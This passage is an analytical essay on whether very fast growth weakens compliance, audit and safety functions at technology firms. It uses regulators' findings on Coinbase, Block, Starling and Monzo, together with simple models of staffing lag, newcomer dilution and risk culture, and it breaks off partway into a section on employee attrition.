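# Does Hypergrowth Erode Safety and Control Functions Inside Technology Firms?

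## What hypergrowth is and what control functions do

Hypergrowth is growth so fast that a firm is largely remade within a year or two. A control function is a team whose job is to check, limit or stop what the rest of the firm does. Examples include compliance, risk management, internal audit, security, trust and safety (the people who police abuse on a platform) and, at AI companies, the staff who test models for dangerous behaviour. Many people suspect that hypergrowth erodes control functions, which is plausible, but this suspicion combines several claims that each need different evidence.

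### How fast is hypergrowth?

*High-growth firms* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), collects more than 20 definitions of a high-growth firm. It relies most on the definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets many statistical standards. Under that definition, a high-growth firm starts with at least ten employees and then increases its staff or its turnover (revenue) by an average of at least 20% a year for three years, which compounds to about 73%. Official bodies differ on the growth threshold. Eurostat's *High-growth enterprise* (2024), a glossary entry from the EU's statistical office, gives both 20% and 10%, and the OECD has itself used 10% in its work on firms that scale up.

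Philbeck (2016), in *What is hypergrowth, and what can we learn from it?*, an article for the World Economic Forum, calls growth of 20–40% a year "rapid" and anything above 40% hypergrowth. Academics use the term more loosely. Moedt, Lechner and Khapova, in *Growing pains during scale-up hypergrowth*, found no agreed definition in the research they reviewed. Some scholars accept 20% a year, others require 50–100%, and one pair counted firms that grew by 500% to 30,000% over five years, or roughly 43% to 213% a year.

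Philbeck's 40% is a sensible minimum for hypergrowth. If a firm's staff grows by 40% a year and nobody leaves, about half the staff after two years will have joined during that time. At 100% a year, three quarters will have.

What is growing matters as much as how fast, because a firm's sales, staff, customers and activity can grow at very different rates. The CMA found that only 20.2% of the UK firms that met the OECD's turnover definition in 2024 were also in the top tenth of firms for employment growth. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling, a British app-based bank, about £29 million in 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that Starling's customers rose from some 43,000 in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, an 84-fold increase, while the number of payments it received from abroad rose from 385 to more than a million, an increase of over 2,500-fold. A bank that planned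 its checks on foreign payments from customer growth would have underestimated the number of payments by a factor of about thirty.

Each kind of growth puts different pressure on control functions. More activity means more work to check, while more staff means more people who do not yet know the rules. Revenue growth does neither by itself, but it increases the amount of money a firm could lose when a control function refuses approval.

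### The three lines

The usual way to divide up control work is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). For example, a payments firm whose app lets people hold and send money must by law identify its customers, watch their transactions for signs of crime and report anything suspicious.

The first line is the people who run the business: the staff who open accounts, the engineers who build the sign-up screen, and their managers. They remain responsible for the risk however many specialists the firm hires. The second line is the compliance team. It decides which documents a new customer must show and which customers need closer checks, tests whether the account-opening staff follow the rules, and challenges their managers when they do not. The third line is internal audit, which reviews a sample of customer files to see whether the first two lines did their jobs and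 reports the results to the board.

Much of the daily work is reviewing alerts. Software flags a transaction that looks odd, and an analyst either clears it or recommends filing a suspicious activity report with the authorities.

Internal audit answers to the board, but the IIA holds that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because they are part of how management makes decisions. The IIA counts information security and quality assurance among these roles, and trust and safety teams and model evaluators seem to belong with them. So most of the control functions that matter at a technology firm depend to some degree on the executives they are supposed to restrain. The IIA allows second-line roles to report directly to the board, which can reduce this dependence. At a young firm, the first and second lines may hardly exist as separate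 teams, since the IIA's model also lets one person hold duties in both.

The IIA replaced this version of the model in July 2026. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, the new text is written mainly for boards. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is unchanged.

### Internal control, material weakness and risk culture

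A control, in the IIA's broad sense, is any action taken to manage risk and make the firm more likely to reach its goals. Identity checks and withdrawal caps are both controls. Accountants use "internal control" more narrowly. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) quotes the 2004 American audit standard, which defines internal control over financial reporting as a process that top executives design or supervise to give reasonable assurance that the accounts are reliable. A material weakness is a flaw in that process which leaves "more than a remote likelihood" that a material misstatement will get through. The test is how likely a misstatement is and how large it would be, so a firm can have a material weakness before any misstatement occurs.

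Risk culture is the set of shared habits that determine whether staff notice danger, report it and act on it. A firm can have excellent written procedures and a poor risk culture. New York's financial regulator, the NYDFS, found something similar at Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2023) described the firm's customer checks as "a simple check-the-box exercise."

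There are four common ways to measure this, and none is very good. The most standardised is the audit opinion. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, managers of American listed companies assess their financial controls every year and, in the regime Ge and McVay describe, the auditor gives an opinion on that assessment. But the opinion covers only financial reporting. The payments firm could open accounts for money launderers and still get a clean opinion if it recorded their deposits correctly.

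Enforcement findings range more widely, but they exist only for firms that a regulator has examined, and regulators do not choose firms at random. The FCA examined Starling as part of a 2021 review of six "challenger" banks, which followed a government warning that fast account opening might attract criminals. Fast-growing firms may therefore appear in enforcement records partly because regulators were more likely to examine them.

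The usual way to measure risk culture is to survey employees on whether they know the rules, would report a problem, and think reporting would change anything. But employees who have stopped speaking up at work may not be candid in a survey either.

The remaining measure is the backlog, which anyone with access can count. At Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, the queue of unreviewed alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 in 2020, according to the NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025). From February 2021 to September 2022, an average of 129 days passed between an alert and the resulting report; Block's procedures gave analysts sixty days to review an alert and make a recommendation. A growing backlog can mean that controls are falling behind, but it can also result from better detection. NYDFS attributed part of Block's backlog to new monitoring tools, which produced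 more alerts. Conversely, a firm that sets its software to flag less will have a shorter queue. With data from one of its vendors, Block's system raised no alert on a Bitcoin transfer until more than 1% of the receiving wallet's exposure was to terrorism-connected wallets.

### What erosion means

Erosion is a fall, over time, in the chance that a control function catches and stops a given piece of dangerous or dishonest activity. For the payments firm, that chance is roughly the product of three shares:

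chance of stopping a bad case = share of alerts reviewed in time × share of bad cases that reviewers recognise × share of recognised cases on which the firm acts

Each share can fall for a different reason. *Lag* lowers the share reviewed in time, because control capacity grows later than the work does. *Dilution* lowers the share recognised, because newcomers arrive so fast that a smaller proportion of staff know the firm's hazards and rules. It also does harm outside the control team, since inexperienced account-opening staff let in more bad cases. *Loss of authority* lowers the share acted on, because someone overrules, bypasses or ignores reviewers who are present and able.

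Suppose the firm begins with 10 reviewers, who can each handle 400 alerts a month, and receives 4,000 alerts a month. A year later it has 30 reviewers and receives 20,000 alerts a month. In both years, 2% of alerts involve real wrongdoing. These figures are invented. The table adds the three problems one at a time.

| Situation | Reviewers | Reviewed in time | Recognised | Acted on | Bad cases stopped | Bad cases missed |
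|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 10 | 100% | 90% | 90% | 65 of 80 | 15 |
| After growth, with lag | 30 | 60% | 90% | 90% | 194 of 400 | 206 |
| With dilution as well | 30 | 60% | 70% | 90% | 151 of 400 | 249 |
| With loss of authority as well | 30 | 60% | 70% | 60% | 101 of 400 | 299 |

With lag alone, the team has tripled in size and stops three times as many bad cases as before, but it also misses nearly fourteen times as many. A manager who looked only at the cases the team stopped would conclude that controls had never been stronger.

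This is why we need to distinguish absolute from relative falls in control capacity. Capacity falls absolutely when a firm lays off reviewers or disbands a team, and relatively when it grows more slowly than the work. In the table, the firm can review 12,000 alerts a month instead of 4,000, but that covers only 60% of all alerts. A firm that answers its critics by pointing to the size of its compliance department rebuts only the charge of an absolute fall.

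Something similar happened at Coinbase. NYDFS found that monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their January 2020 level, and that more than 100,000 alerts were awaiting review by the end of 2021. The company brought in over a thousand outside contractors, whom it did not properly train or supervise, and reported in April 2022 that the backlog was gone. When an audit firm sampled the work of three contractors who had together cleared about 73,000 alerts, more than half of the sample failed the quality check. For one contractor and one type of alert, the failure rate was 96%. Coinbase had raised the share of alerts reviewed but lowered the share recognised, which the backlog figure did not measure.

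Real cases are often hard to classify. In September 2021 Starling agreed with the FCA not to open new accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls, but it then opened more than 54,000 such accounts. A consultancy hired by Starling found that senior managers lacked anti-money-laundering experience and that no single person had enough authority to enforce the restriction. This is certainly a case of weak authority, but it is less clearly one of dilution, because the inexperience was at the top of the bank and the finding does not link it to a rush of new staff.

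### The claim as an argument

With these terms in hand, the worry about hypergrowth can take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. Very fast growth strains control functions, through lag, dilution or loss of authority.
2. The strain causes failures: harm gets through that the control function would otherwise have stopped.
3. Those failures would not have happened, or would have been far fewer, had the same firm grown more slowly.
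4. AI companies are similar enough to the firms in the evidence for the lesson to apply to them.

If all four are true, hypergrowth at an AI company is in itself a reason to expect weaker safety work there.

The easiest premise to support is that growth strains controls. Regulators found much the same strain at Coinbase, Block and Starling, and the FCA also found it at Monzo, another British app-based bank, whose customer numbers grew almost tenfold between 2018 and 2022. Some direct evidence also links strain to failure. NYDFS identified possible money laundering and potential drug trafficking among the activity that Coinbase did not at first catch because of its backlog.

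The argument that hypergrowth erodes controls is weakest on whether slower growth would have prevented the failures. NYDFS found serious deficiencies in Coinbase's conduct from July 2018 to December 2019, before the surge in customers. The problem is clearer at Starling, whose software checked customers' names against only a fraction of the official sanctions list from 2017 until January 2023, according to the FCA. A bank growing much more slowly could have installed the same faulty software. Slower growth would have exposed fewer customers to the fault and perhaps given somebody time to notice it. So growth may create weaknesses, or it may multiply the damage from existing ones. Either would be a reason to worry about a fast-growing firm, but the firm needs to slow down in the first case and find its faults before it expands in the second.

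The cases so far are mostly from finance, where control work comes in small, countable units and a firm can at least try to keep up by hiring. At an AI company, a million extra users may add little to the work of testing a new model for dangerous behaviour, but a faster release schedule or a more capable model could add a great deal. If so, revenue and user numbers may not reflect the growth that matters most for AI safety teams.

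## Control capacity that arrives after the work it must check

Even a firm with plenty of money can rarely avoid lag by hiring more reviewers as soon as it needs them. Two older arguments about how firms grow explain why.

### Why control teams grow slowly

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm's existing managers limit how fast it can grow. Expansion requires managers who know the firm and have worked with one another. Even able outside hires lack this experience and gain it only by working alongside existing managers, who must also keep the business running. This limits how many newcomers a firm can absorb in a year, however much it can afford to pay.

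Under Penrose's theory, a firm that grows very fast in one period should grow more slowly in the next, as *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* explains. Although the theory is well known, *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth* (2018) calls this prediction "relatively less investigated."

Technology firms can partly escape Penrose's limit. Once an app-based bank has built its sign-up screen, it can take on another million customers with few extra managers, but it will need more compliance staff as long as people must review the alerts. In the firms Penrose had in mind, a shortage of experienced people would have slowed the whole business, including the part that created the work to be checked. At a software firm, it slows only the checking while customers keep arriving. This is probably the main reason to expect controls to lag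 at technology firms in particular.

The second argument comes from the management scholars Dierickx and Cool (1989), who coined the term *time compression diseconomies* for the extra cost, or lost quality, of building a capability in a hurry. In one of their examples, a business student tries to learn two years of material in one, but doubling the teaching does not double what the student absorbs. A compliance analyst likewise learns to recognise money laundering partly by seeing many real cases, and there is a limit to how much extra trainers can speed this up.

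Hiring outside experts can also be difficult. In *Coinbase just reached a $100M settlement with New York regulators* (Schwartz, 2023), Eric Soufer, a consultant and former adviser to two New York attorneys general, said that even law-abiding cryptocurrency companies struggled with anti-money-laundering rules because such experts were hard to find.

### The arithmetic of delay

A simple model shows how much damage a delay can do. It is only an illustration. Suppose the work to be checked multiplies by G every year. The firm always hires enough reviewers for today's load, but they become effective L years later, once managers have approved the budget, found the recruits and trained them. Today's team is therefore the right size for the load of L years ago, and the load has since multiplied by G to the power of L. The share of today's work that the team can check is

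coverage = 1 / G^L = G^−L

If work doubles every year and the delay is six months, coverage is about 71%. If work triples every year and the delay is nine months, coverage is about 44%. At 20% annual growth, the OECD's threshold for high growth, a nine-month delay leaves coverage at 87%, and a team could probably make up the shortfall with overtime.

In this model, coverage stays the same as long as G and L do, but the unchecked work piles up. Suppose a payments firm that has been tripling every year starts the year with 4,000 alerts a month. With a nine-month delay, about 87,000 alerts arrive during the year and the team reviews about 38,000 of them. The remaining 49,000 would take the team more than nine months to clear at its year-end pace, even if no new alerts came in. If growth then stopped, the last recruits would eventually let the team keep up with new alerts, but the backlog would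 remain. Clearing it would take more reviewers than the firm would need afterwards, which is one reason to use temporary contractors.

The obvious remedy is to hire for the load the firm expects when the recruits will be ready. If the firm forecasts that work will multiply by F each year, coverage becomes

coverage = (F / G)^L

A correct forecast makes F equal to G and closes the gap. A firm that forecasts doubling and then triples, with a nine-month delay, covers about 74% of its work, compared with 44% without a forecast. If it forecasts tripling and only doubles, with the same delay, it has about 36% more reviewers than it needs. The extra salaries show up in the accounts at once, while the cost of missed cases may not show up for years, so a finance department will tend to prefer the low forecast.

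Forecasting errors leave less work unchecked when recruits become effective sooner. If recruits become effective in three months, the firm that forecast doubling but then tripled can check 90% of its work.

The model understates the problem at the fastest-growing firms by treating L as fixed. By Penrose's argument, L should rise with G, because the same few experienced reviewers have to train more recruits while doing their own work.

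The regulators' findings on Coinbase, Starling and Monzo contain enough figures to estimate G. They do not give L, so the last column of the table assumes a six-month delay and no forecasting.

| Firm and measure | Total growth | Growth per year | Coverage with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, monthly transactions, January 2020 to November 2021 | 25-fold | 5.8-fold | 42% |
| Starling, customers, 2017 to 2023 | 84-fold | 2.1-fold | 69% |
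| Starling, payments received from abroad, 2017 to 2020 | 614-fold | 8.5-fold | 34% |
| Monzo, customers, February 2018 to February 2022 | 9.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 75% |

From these numbers, we would expect Coinbase to have had a severe problem with volume and Monzo a moderate one. The expectation for Coinbase holds up well, but Monzo's failures were worse than its growth rate alone would suggest.

### Coinbase and the unreviewed alerts

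NYDFS said Coinbase's backlog of more than 100,000 alerts arose in substantial part because the company could not predict or manage the growing number of alerts and had too few compliance staff. In the model's terms, F was too low and L too long. Customer sign-ups in May 2021 were fifteen times their January 2020 level. If Coinbase had staffed its compliance team for transactions to double each year, with a nine-month delay, the team would have covered about 45% of the work that arrived.

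Coinbase's controls were weak before the surge. Until December 2020, it often did not give new retail customers an informed risk rating, and its customer files historically held little more than a copy of a photo ID. By the end of 2021, Coinbase had a second queue of more than 14,000 customers awaiting enhanced due diligence, the deeper check that high-risk customers require. Coinbase had to report suspicious activity within 30 days of detecting it, but NYDFS found that it filed some reports more than six months after first learning of the activity.

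At least one of Coinbase's control failures was not caused by volume. In spring 2021 a person claiming to work for a corporation opened a Coinbase account in its name without the identification that Coinbase's policy required. The same person used an online form to request a daily withdrawal limit fifty times higher, and Coinbase granted the request although the account had never been used. More than $150 million then passed through the account in a single day. Coinbase learned of this six days later from the corporation's bank, and the money was eventually recovered. A rule against raising limits on unused accounts would have prevented this and needs hardly any staff to apply.

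Coinbase's attempt to clear the backlog is an example of time compression. In late 2021 it told NYDFS that it would finish by the end of February 2022, and it brought in about a thousand contractors to meet that deadline. NYDFS found that the training did not scale to so many people and that Coinbase did not properly track who attended. After the contractors' work failed quality checks, Coinbase decided to re-review about 52,000 of the 73,000 alerts that the three worst contractors had cleared. Its own quality reviews had revealed serious problems by March 2022, before it reported the backlog resolved, but it did not tell NYDFS until July.

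Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty in January 2023 and agreed to spend at least another $50 million on compliance within two years. By the time of the settlement, it had hired new compliance leaders, introduced risk ratings for all new accounts and improved the software its investigators used. Schwartz reported that Coinbase's chief legal officer, Paul Grewal, called the settlement "a critical step in our commitment to continuous improvement."

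According to NYDFS, Coinbase had known of some of the problems since at least 2018 through its own assessments and outside reviews, so surprise does not explain all of this. Nobody could have confidently forecast the cryptocurrency boom of 2021, but Coinbase would have entered it in a better position if it had fixed its known weaknesses in 2019.

### Starling and Monzo: controls built for a smaller bank

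In 2016, before Monzo launched current accounts, an outside consultant judged its anti-money-laundering procedures "adequate based on the size and complexity of the bank." In the four years after February 2018, Monzo grew from 590,000 customers to 5.8 million and from £2.7 million in revenue to £154 million, and added business accounts and loans.

To keep sign-up quick, Monzo asked new customers for little information and relied on monitoring their transactions afterwards. The FCA found that this approach became inadequate as Monzo's customers and products multiplied. Monitoring compares what customers do with what would be expected of them, and Monzo had not asked about their occupations or how they planned to use their accounts. In the first half of 2019, 45% of its alerts ended up marked "undecided." An independent expert later examined 30 alerts that Monzo's reviewers had not escalated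 and disagreed with the outcome in 14.

More reviewers would have helped only a little, because they too would have lacked the information. The lag at Monzo was in the design of its controls. The same may be true of its competitors. The FCA found in its 2021 review that most of the challenger banks it examined did not collect details of customers' income and occupation.

Some of Monzo's weaknesses also resulted from its own decisions. In early 2019 it stopped verifying addresses because it had decided that a failed address check was a poor sign of criminal intent. Its own data gave some reason to doubt this, since 47% of the customers it considered higher risk had failed the check, compared with about 20% of existing customers. Customers later gave Buckingham Palace and 10 Downing Street as their addresses. In August 2018 Monzo checked nearly 70,000 customers against a national fraud database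 run by CIFAS and found matches for 8.72%, a high rate by CIFAS's standards. It did not begin checking applicants against the database until July 2020.

The FCA told Monzo in December 2017 that it knew too little about its customers, and three internal reports in 2018 and 2019 made similar criticisms. Monzo was still not collecting information on the purpose of accounts at the start of August 2020, 32 months after the FCA's letter. With L set to 32 months and Monzo's average growth rate, the formula gives a fall in coverage from 75% to about 22%, though the exact figure means little because the formula was not built for controls of this kind. Hiring and training could explain perhaps six or nine months of the delay, and the rest was the time Monzo took to act on the criticisms.

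Starling had a similar delay. An internal audit in November 2018 found significant gaps in its financial crime controls and recommended closing them within a year where practical. The FCA was concerned that Starling had not adequately conveyed these findings to its board. Starling began its improvement plan in March 2021, 28 months after the audit and about two weeks after a critical letter from the regulator. By then, the number of payments it received from abroad each year had risen from a few hundred in 2017 to 236,527 in 2020.

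### How both banks breached their restrictions

A regulator can give a lagging control team time to catch up by stopping the riskiest part of the work from growing. The FCA did this with Monzo in August 2020 and Starling in September 2021. At the FCA's request, each bank applied for a binding requirement not to open accounts for high-risk customers while it repaired its controls. Both banks could still take other customers, and both breached the requirement on a large scale.

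Starling opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 high-risk customers. Monzo had opened 33,039 accounts in breach by June 2022. Of these, 26,325 were for high-risk customers, and for the rest Monzo had skipped required steps or failed to document its decisions. Monzo also estimated that it may have taken on 34,262 high-risk customers because it had not applied some of its new controls or had applied them to incorrect information, though this count may overlap with the accounts opened in breach.

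Monzo and Starling had to turn away high-risk customers, but neither was good at recognising them. Monzo had no clear definition of a high-risk customer, so its restriction came with 19 sub-requirements that defined the term, and Starling's came with 20. Staff had to turn each sub-requirement into a working rule in the sign-up process, which was the kind of work the banks had been doing badly.

At Starling, the engineers who had to change the software did not know the restriction existed, and internal audit did not know until late 2022. Starling added some checks at the start, such as sending applicants with identification from certain countries to a manual queue, but it had no formal programme for monitoring whether it was complying. In July 2022 it discovered that a faulty control had let 294 people open new accounts after the bank had removed them over financial crime concerns. It fixed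 the fault within a day, and a wider review then found thousands more accounts opened in breach. A consultancy later found that Starling's financial crime team had been short of staff throughout 2022, and that some of the information reaching managers and the board concerned how to get the restriction reduced or removed rather than whether it was working.

Monzo's problem was partly haste. Its new rules did not cover applications already in progress when the restriction began, and it accepted applications from devices already linked to at least two other customers. A law firm hired by Monzo concluded that responsibility had been unclear, few specialists had been available, and the speed of the work had severely weakened the testing. Some testers did not know that the controls had to satisfy the restriction. In February 2021, after reporting its first breach, Monzo told the FCA that it had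 found no systemic issues. Its full review later that year found many more breaches.

To apply a restriction on one type of customer, a bank therefore needs some of the same skills it was restricted for lacking. A limit on the total number of new customers, such as the one the German regulator placed on the app-based bank N26, is much easier for a weak control team to apply, because the bank only has to count them.

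The financial incentive to comply was also small. The FCA calculated that Starling earned about £900,000 from the customers it took on in breach. Monzo's revenue from the affected accounts was about £4.5 million, and the usual method of setting fines gave a penalty of only £805,250 for that part of the case. The FCA added £10 million, partly because it feared firms might otherwise decide growth was worth the risk of breaking such restrictions.

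After discounts for settling early, Starling was fined £28,959,426 and Monzo £21,091,300. Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings in full and apologised. Retail Banker International reported that Starling had found the breaches itself and told the regulator, although the FCA noted that the bank waited about a month to report the first one. Monzo's chief executive, TS Anil, told Fortune (2025) that the findings concerned a period that ended three years earlier and that the problems were "firmly in the past."

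The regulator's findings do not include a total for what either bank spent on repairs. Starling significantly increased its compliance staff, rescreened its customers and hired outsiders to test its systems. Monzo expanded its financial crime teams, reviewed 217,000 existing customers and ended its relationship with 44,163 of them. The time this took is easier to measure than the cost. Monzo's restriction ended in February 2025, four and a half years after it began, and Starling's was still in force when the regulator fined the bank in September 2024.

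Growth is not the only cause of failures like these. When the FCA listed earlier cases that should have warned Monzo, it named Standard Bank, Barclays and Deutsche Bank, which were old institutions growing much more slowly than Monzo.

### Does automation remove lag?

If people are the bottleneck, a firm could try to replace them with software. An automated check that works for 10,000 customers can usually work for 10 million once the firm buys more computing power, so L falls almost to zero. Starling's experience gives some support for this. In January 2023 it began testing daily whether it was complying with its restriction, and by the end of May it had automated the daily controls. Breaches then fell sharply, although Starling did not report its first month without one until April 2024.

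But Starling's worst failure, its faulty sanctions check, was in a system that was already automated. The bank had configured the software to check customers against only those people on the sanctions list who had UK citizenship or residency, 39 of the 3,088 listed. The software had enough capacity to keep up with millions of new customers, but it checked all of them against this small part of the list.

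Staff might have noticed the problem sooner if anyone had been monitoring the output. Between July 2022 and January 2023, Starling's sanctions screening system produced no alerts for individual customers. A compliance team that judged itself by its backlog would have seen this as a good result. The FCA found that Starling kept no regular figures on sanctions alerts and had no record of ever testing the system. The lag at Starling was in testing. The compliance department did not review sanctions screening until early 2023, and internal audit did not review it until later that year.

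Coinbase's European arm made a similar mistake, and the Central Bank of Ireland fined it about €21.5 million. *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025) reports that faults in the setup of the company's monitoring system left more than 30 million transactions without proper checks over twelve months. They were worth over €176 billion and made up about 31% of the company's transactions in that period. Coinbase traced the problem to three coding errors that affected five of its 21 monitoring scenarios, and said it had fixed them within two to three weeks of discovery, according to The Block's *Central Bank of Ireland fines Coinbase Europe $25 million* (2025). But the Central Bank found that the company needed almost three years to finish checking the affected transactions, which led to 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions.

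Automation changes how errors are distributed. An overworked team of analysts misses some cases of every kind, and managers can see the problem in its backlog, whereas a faulty program misses every case of a certain kind and may do so without any warning sign. The number it misses depends on how much work passes through it before somebody finds the fault, so the same delay in testing does more damage at a faster-growing firm.

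Software can also create work for people. When Starling rechecked its past payments with a suitable tool, nearly 4 million payments produced 795,712 alerts, about one for every five. The review took 16 months. A firm that automates detection without adding reviewers may simply move the queue from detection to review, much as Block's new monitoring tools lengthened its backlog.

On balance, automation seems to help with lag, provided that the firm tests the system when it is installed and keeps testing it. Testing does not have to grow in step with the number of customers, so a fast-growing firm can keep up with it much more easily than with manual review. Testing early also means that fewer customers have to be rescreened if the firm finds a fault. Starling had about 43,000 customers in the year it misconfigured its sanctions software, but by the time it found the fault, it had to rescreen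 3.5 million.

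## New staff and the dilution of experience and risk culture

Where a firm cannot automate a check, it has to hire people to do it. Each new analyst adds capacity but lowers the team's average experience. This dilution can happen even if every experienced employee stays.

### How fast newcomers become the majority

Suppose a firm starts the year with N employees. Its headcount grows by a fraction g during the year, and a fraction a of the people who were there at the start leave. The firm ends the year with N(1 + g) employees, of whom N(1 − a) were there at the start. The other N(g + a) are new, so

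share with under a year's tenure = (g + a) / (1 + g)

The table uses 15% attrition throughout. The two-year column assumes that both rates hold for two years and that recent hires are as likely to leave as anyone else.

| Headcount growth per year | Joined in the past year | Joined in the past two years | Newcomers per remaining employee, after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 40% | 0.3 |
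| 40% | 39% | 63% | 0.6 |
| 100% | 57.5% | 82% | 1.4 |
| 200% | 72% | 92% | 2.5 |

The formula assumes that the firm replaces everyone who leaves and that nobody who leaves comes back. It also counts a compliance officer with 20 years at another bank as just as new as a graduate. An attrition rate of 15% is realistic for young technology firms. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) found an average of about 13% a year at 101 such firms in Silicon Valley.

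Suppose two firms each start with 100 people and lose 15 of them over a year, while one firm grows by 10% and the other doubles. Both keep 85 experienced staff, but those at the first firm have 25 newcomers to train and supervise, and those at the second have 115.

Bort, Yu and Wiklund point out in *Why Startup Success Can Become Employee Stress* (2025) that revenue growth mainly strains systems and managers, while headcount growth strains culture. Inside a control team, though, the faster a firm reduces lag by hiring, the worse dilution becomes. A compliance department that triples in a year to clear a backlog will be about 72% newcomers, even if the rest of the firm is barely growing.

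### What injury records show about inexperience

Researchers have much better data on how inexperience affects injuries than on how it affects compliance work. Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013), in *Job tenure and work injuries*, linked a 1% sample of Italian social security records to the national register of injuries that kept someone off work for more than three days. They studied 58,271 men in manual jobs or apprenticeships who started private-sector contracts between 1998 and 2003. These men had 10,260 injuries.

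Workers had 10.2 injuries per 100 person-years of work in their first six months in a job. The rate was 9.0 in the next six months, 7.9 in the second year and 7.2 after that. New workers are often younger and work in different industries, but the risk in the first six months was still higher than after two years when adjusted for year and country of birth, industry, firm size, region and earlier experience in the same industry. It was 41% higher among the youngest men, 32% higher among those aged 31 to 40, and 22% higher among those over 40.

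These differences are moderate. Before adjustment, the annual injury rate was about 9.6 per 100 workers in their first year and 7.5 afterwards. At those rates, a firm that doubled its workforce and had 57.5% newcomers would have an injury rate of about 8.7 per 100. A firm that grew by 10% and had 23% newcomers would have a rate of about 8.0, so doubling would raise the rate by only about 9%.

The same arithmetic applies to control work. In the first section's invented example, dilution cut the share of bad cases that reviewers recognised from 90% to 70%. For a rise in the share of newcomers from 23% to 57.5% to cause that 20-point drop by itself, newcomers' recognition rate would have to be about 57 points below veterans', for instance 38% against 95%. That gap is very large, although Coinbase's contractors show that badly trained reviewers can do very poorly.

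Some of the more dramatic injury statistics are weaker than they look because they give new workers' share of injuries, not their injury rate. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, a review of research on young workers, cites a finding that 67% of accidents in Bhutanese technical institutes happened to workers with less than a month on the job. *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination* cites a count of more than 86,000 injuries to mining workers, 28% of them in the first year of employment. If 28% of the miners were in their first year, new miners were in no more danger than anyone else. But the same paper also cites early American data in which both injury rates and shares were highest in the first three months.

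Some of the extra risk may come from the work newcomers are given rather than from their inexperience. *Overrepresentation of New Workers in Jobs with Multiple Carcinogen Exposures in Canada* shows that new workers in Canada are more likely than others to hold jobs with several carcinogen exposures. Bena and colleagues adjusted for industry but not for the exact task. *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience on Worker Health*, a study of miners, notes that even the largest meta-analyses in this field have mixed findings.

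Injuries also provide faster feedback than missed cases. A worker who puts a hand in the wrong place finds out immediately, but an analyst who wrongly clears a money launderer may never find out. Analysts may therefore take longer than factory workers to become good at their jobs, and some may not improve much unless somebody checks their decisions and tells them what they missed.

### Who teaches the newcomers?

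There are good reasons to think that dilution also slows learning, which would make it more damaging. In their review of hypergrowth, Moedt and colleagues point out that a few newcomers can settle into a team gradually. When 20–50% of the team is new, it becomes crucial to train the newcomers quickly, and there may be nobody experienced to do it. Managers put off training to deal with urgent work, so new staff make more mistakes, and people are often unsure who is responsible for what.

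By this account, the harm should rise faster than the share of newcomers. In the table, each newcomer has more than three veterans to learn from at 10% growth, but newcomers outnumber veterans at 100% growth. The veterans also still have their own work to do, which is Penrose's limit on growth.

Formal training may not make up for this. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* describes Canadian research in which apprentices often sidestepped safety rules to meet production demands unless experienced co-workers showed them how to work safely and quickly enough. Similarly, a new employee at a payments firm can learn the rules for checking customers' identities in an afternoon, but needs a colleague to show them what to do when a sales manager wants an account opened by five o'clock and one document is missing.

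The evidence for all this is thinner than readers might expect from such a long review. For the central claim about untrained teams, Moedt and colleagues rely on a 1978 article by Kotter and Sathe. They found few studies of culture inside hypergrowth firms, and much of what they report on the subject comes from a 2018 book by Hoffman and Yeh. The mechanism is plausible and managers have described it for decades, but none of this work measures how much more often a team diluted by new hires misses a danger.

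### Can a culture survive rapid growth?

Newcomers have to learn a firm's risk culture, and Moedt and colleagues describe several ways growth makes it harder to pass on. Founders can no longer choose or meet every recruit, and there are too few established staff to explain how things work. Newcomers also bring expectations from earlier jobs, so different groups in the same firm may interpret the same value statement differently. This matters for safety because people rely on culture when the written rules do not cover a situation, which happens often in a fast-growing firm.

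J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll treated organisational culture as a matter of demography. They published a simulation of cultural transmission in 1991 and later a book on the subject. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the book's model has three components: hiring, socialisation (how staff absorb the culture after they arrive) and turnover. Harrison and Carroll found that the flow of people in and out has a central influence on culture.

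A much simpler model with the same components shows what growth can and cannot do. Give every employee a score from 0 to 1 for how fully they share the firm's safety habits. Newcomers arrive with a score of h. Each year, those who stay close a fraction s of the gap between their score and 1. If r is the share of newcomers from the tenure formula, the average score settles at

average score = [(1 − r)s + rh] / (r + s − rs)

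Suppose h and s are both 0.5. At 10% growth and 15% attrition, the average settles at about 0.81. If growth then jumps to 100% a year, the average falls to 0.67 after one year and 0.64 after two. In this model, faster growth weakens the culture, but most of the decline comes in the first year, and after the second the culture barely changes even if the firm keeps growing at that rate.

Hiring can more than make up for the loss. If the fast-growing firm chooses people who already share most of its safety habits, with h at 0.8, its average settles at 0.85, higher than at the slow-growing firm. Selection matters more at high growth because more of the staff are new. Turnover can also help if mainly people who fit the culture badly leave. Both results go against a simple dilution claim, but they depend on careful hiring, and Moedt and colleagues note that the faster a firm grows, the less time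 managers have to assess candidates. The model also assumes that the firm's habits were good to begin with; if they were bad, newcomers would improve them.

Another possible cause is a firm's size rather than its growth rate. In a formal model by Cordes, Richerson and Schwesinger, cooperation inside a firm deteriorates rapidly once the firm passes a critical size, which depends on how its members learn from one another. If so, slower growth would delay the problem and give managers more time to prepare, but would not prevent it.

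### When the veterans leave

The tenure formula treats attrition as separate from growth, but growth could also drive experienced people out. The best evidence on this comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of young Silicon Valley technology firms that began in 1994. Baron and colleagues asked founders how they had planned to attract, select and control their staff, and identified five common models:

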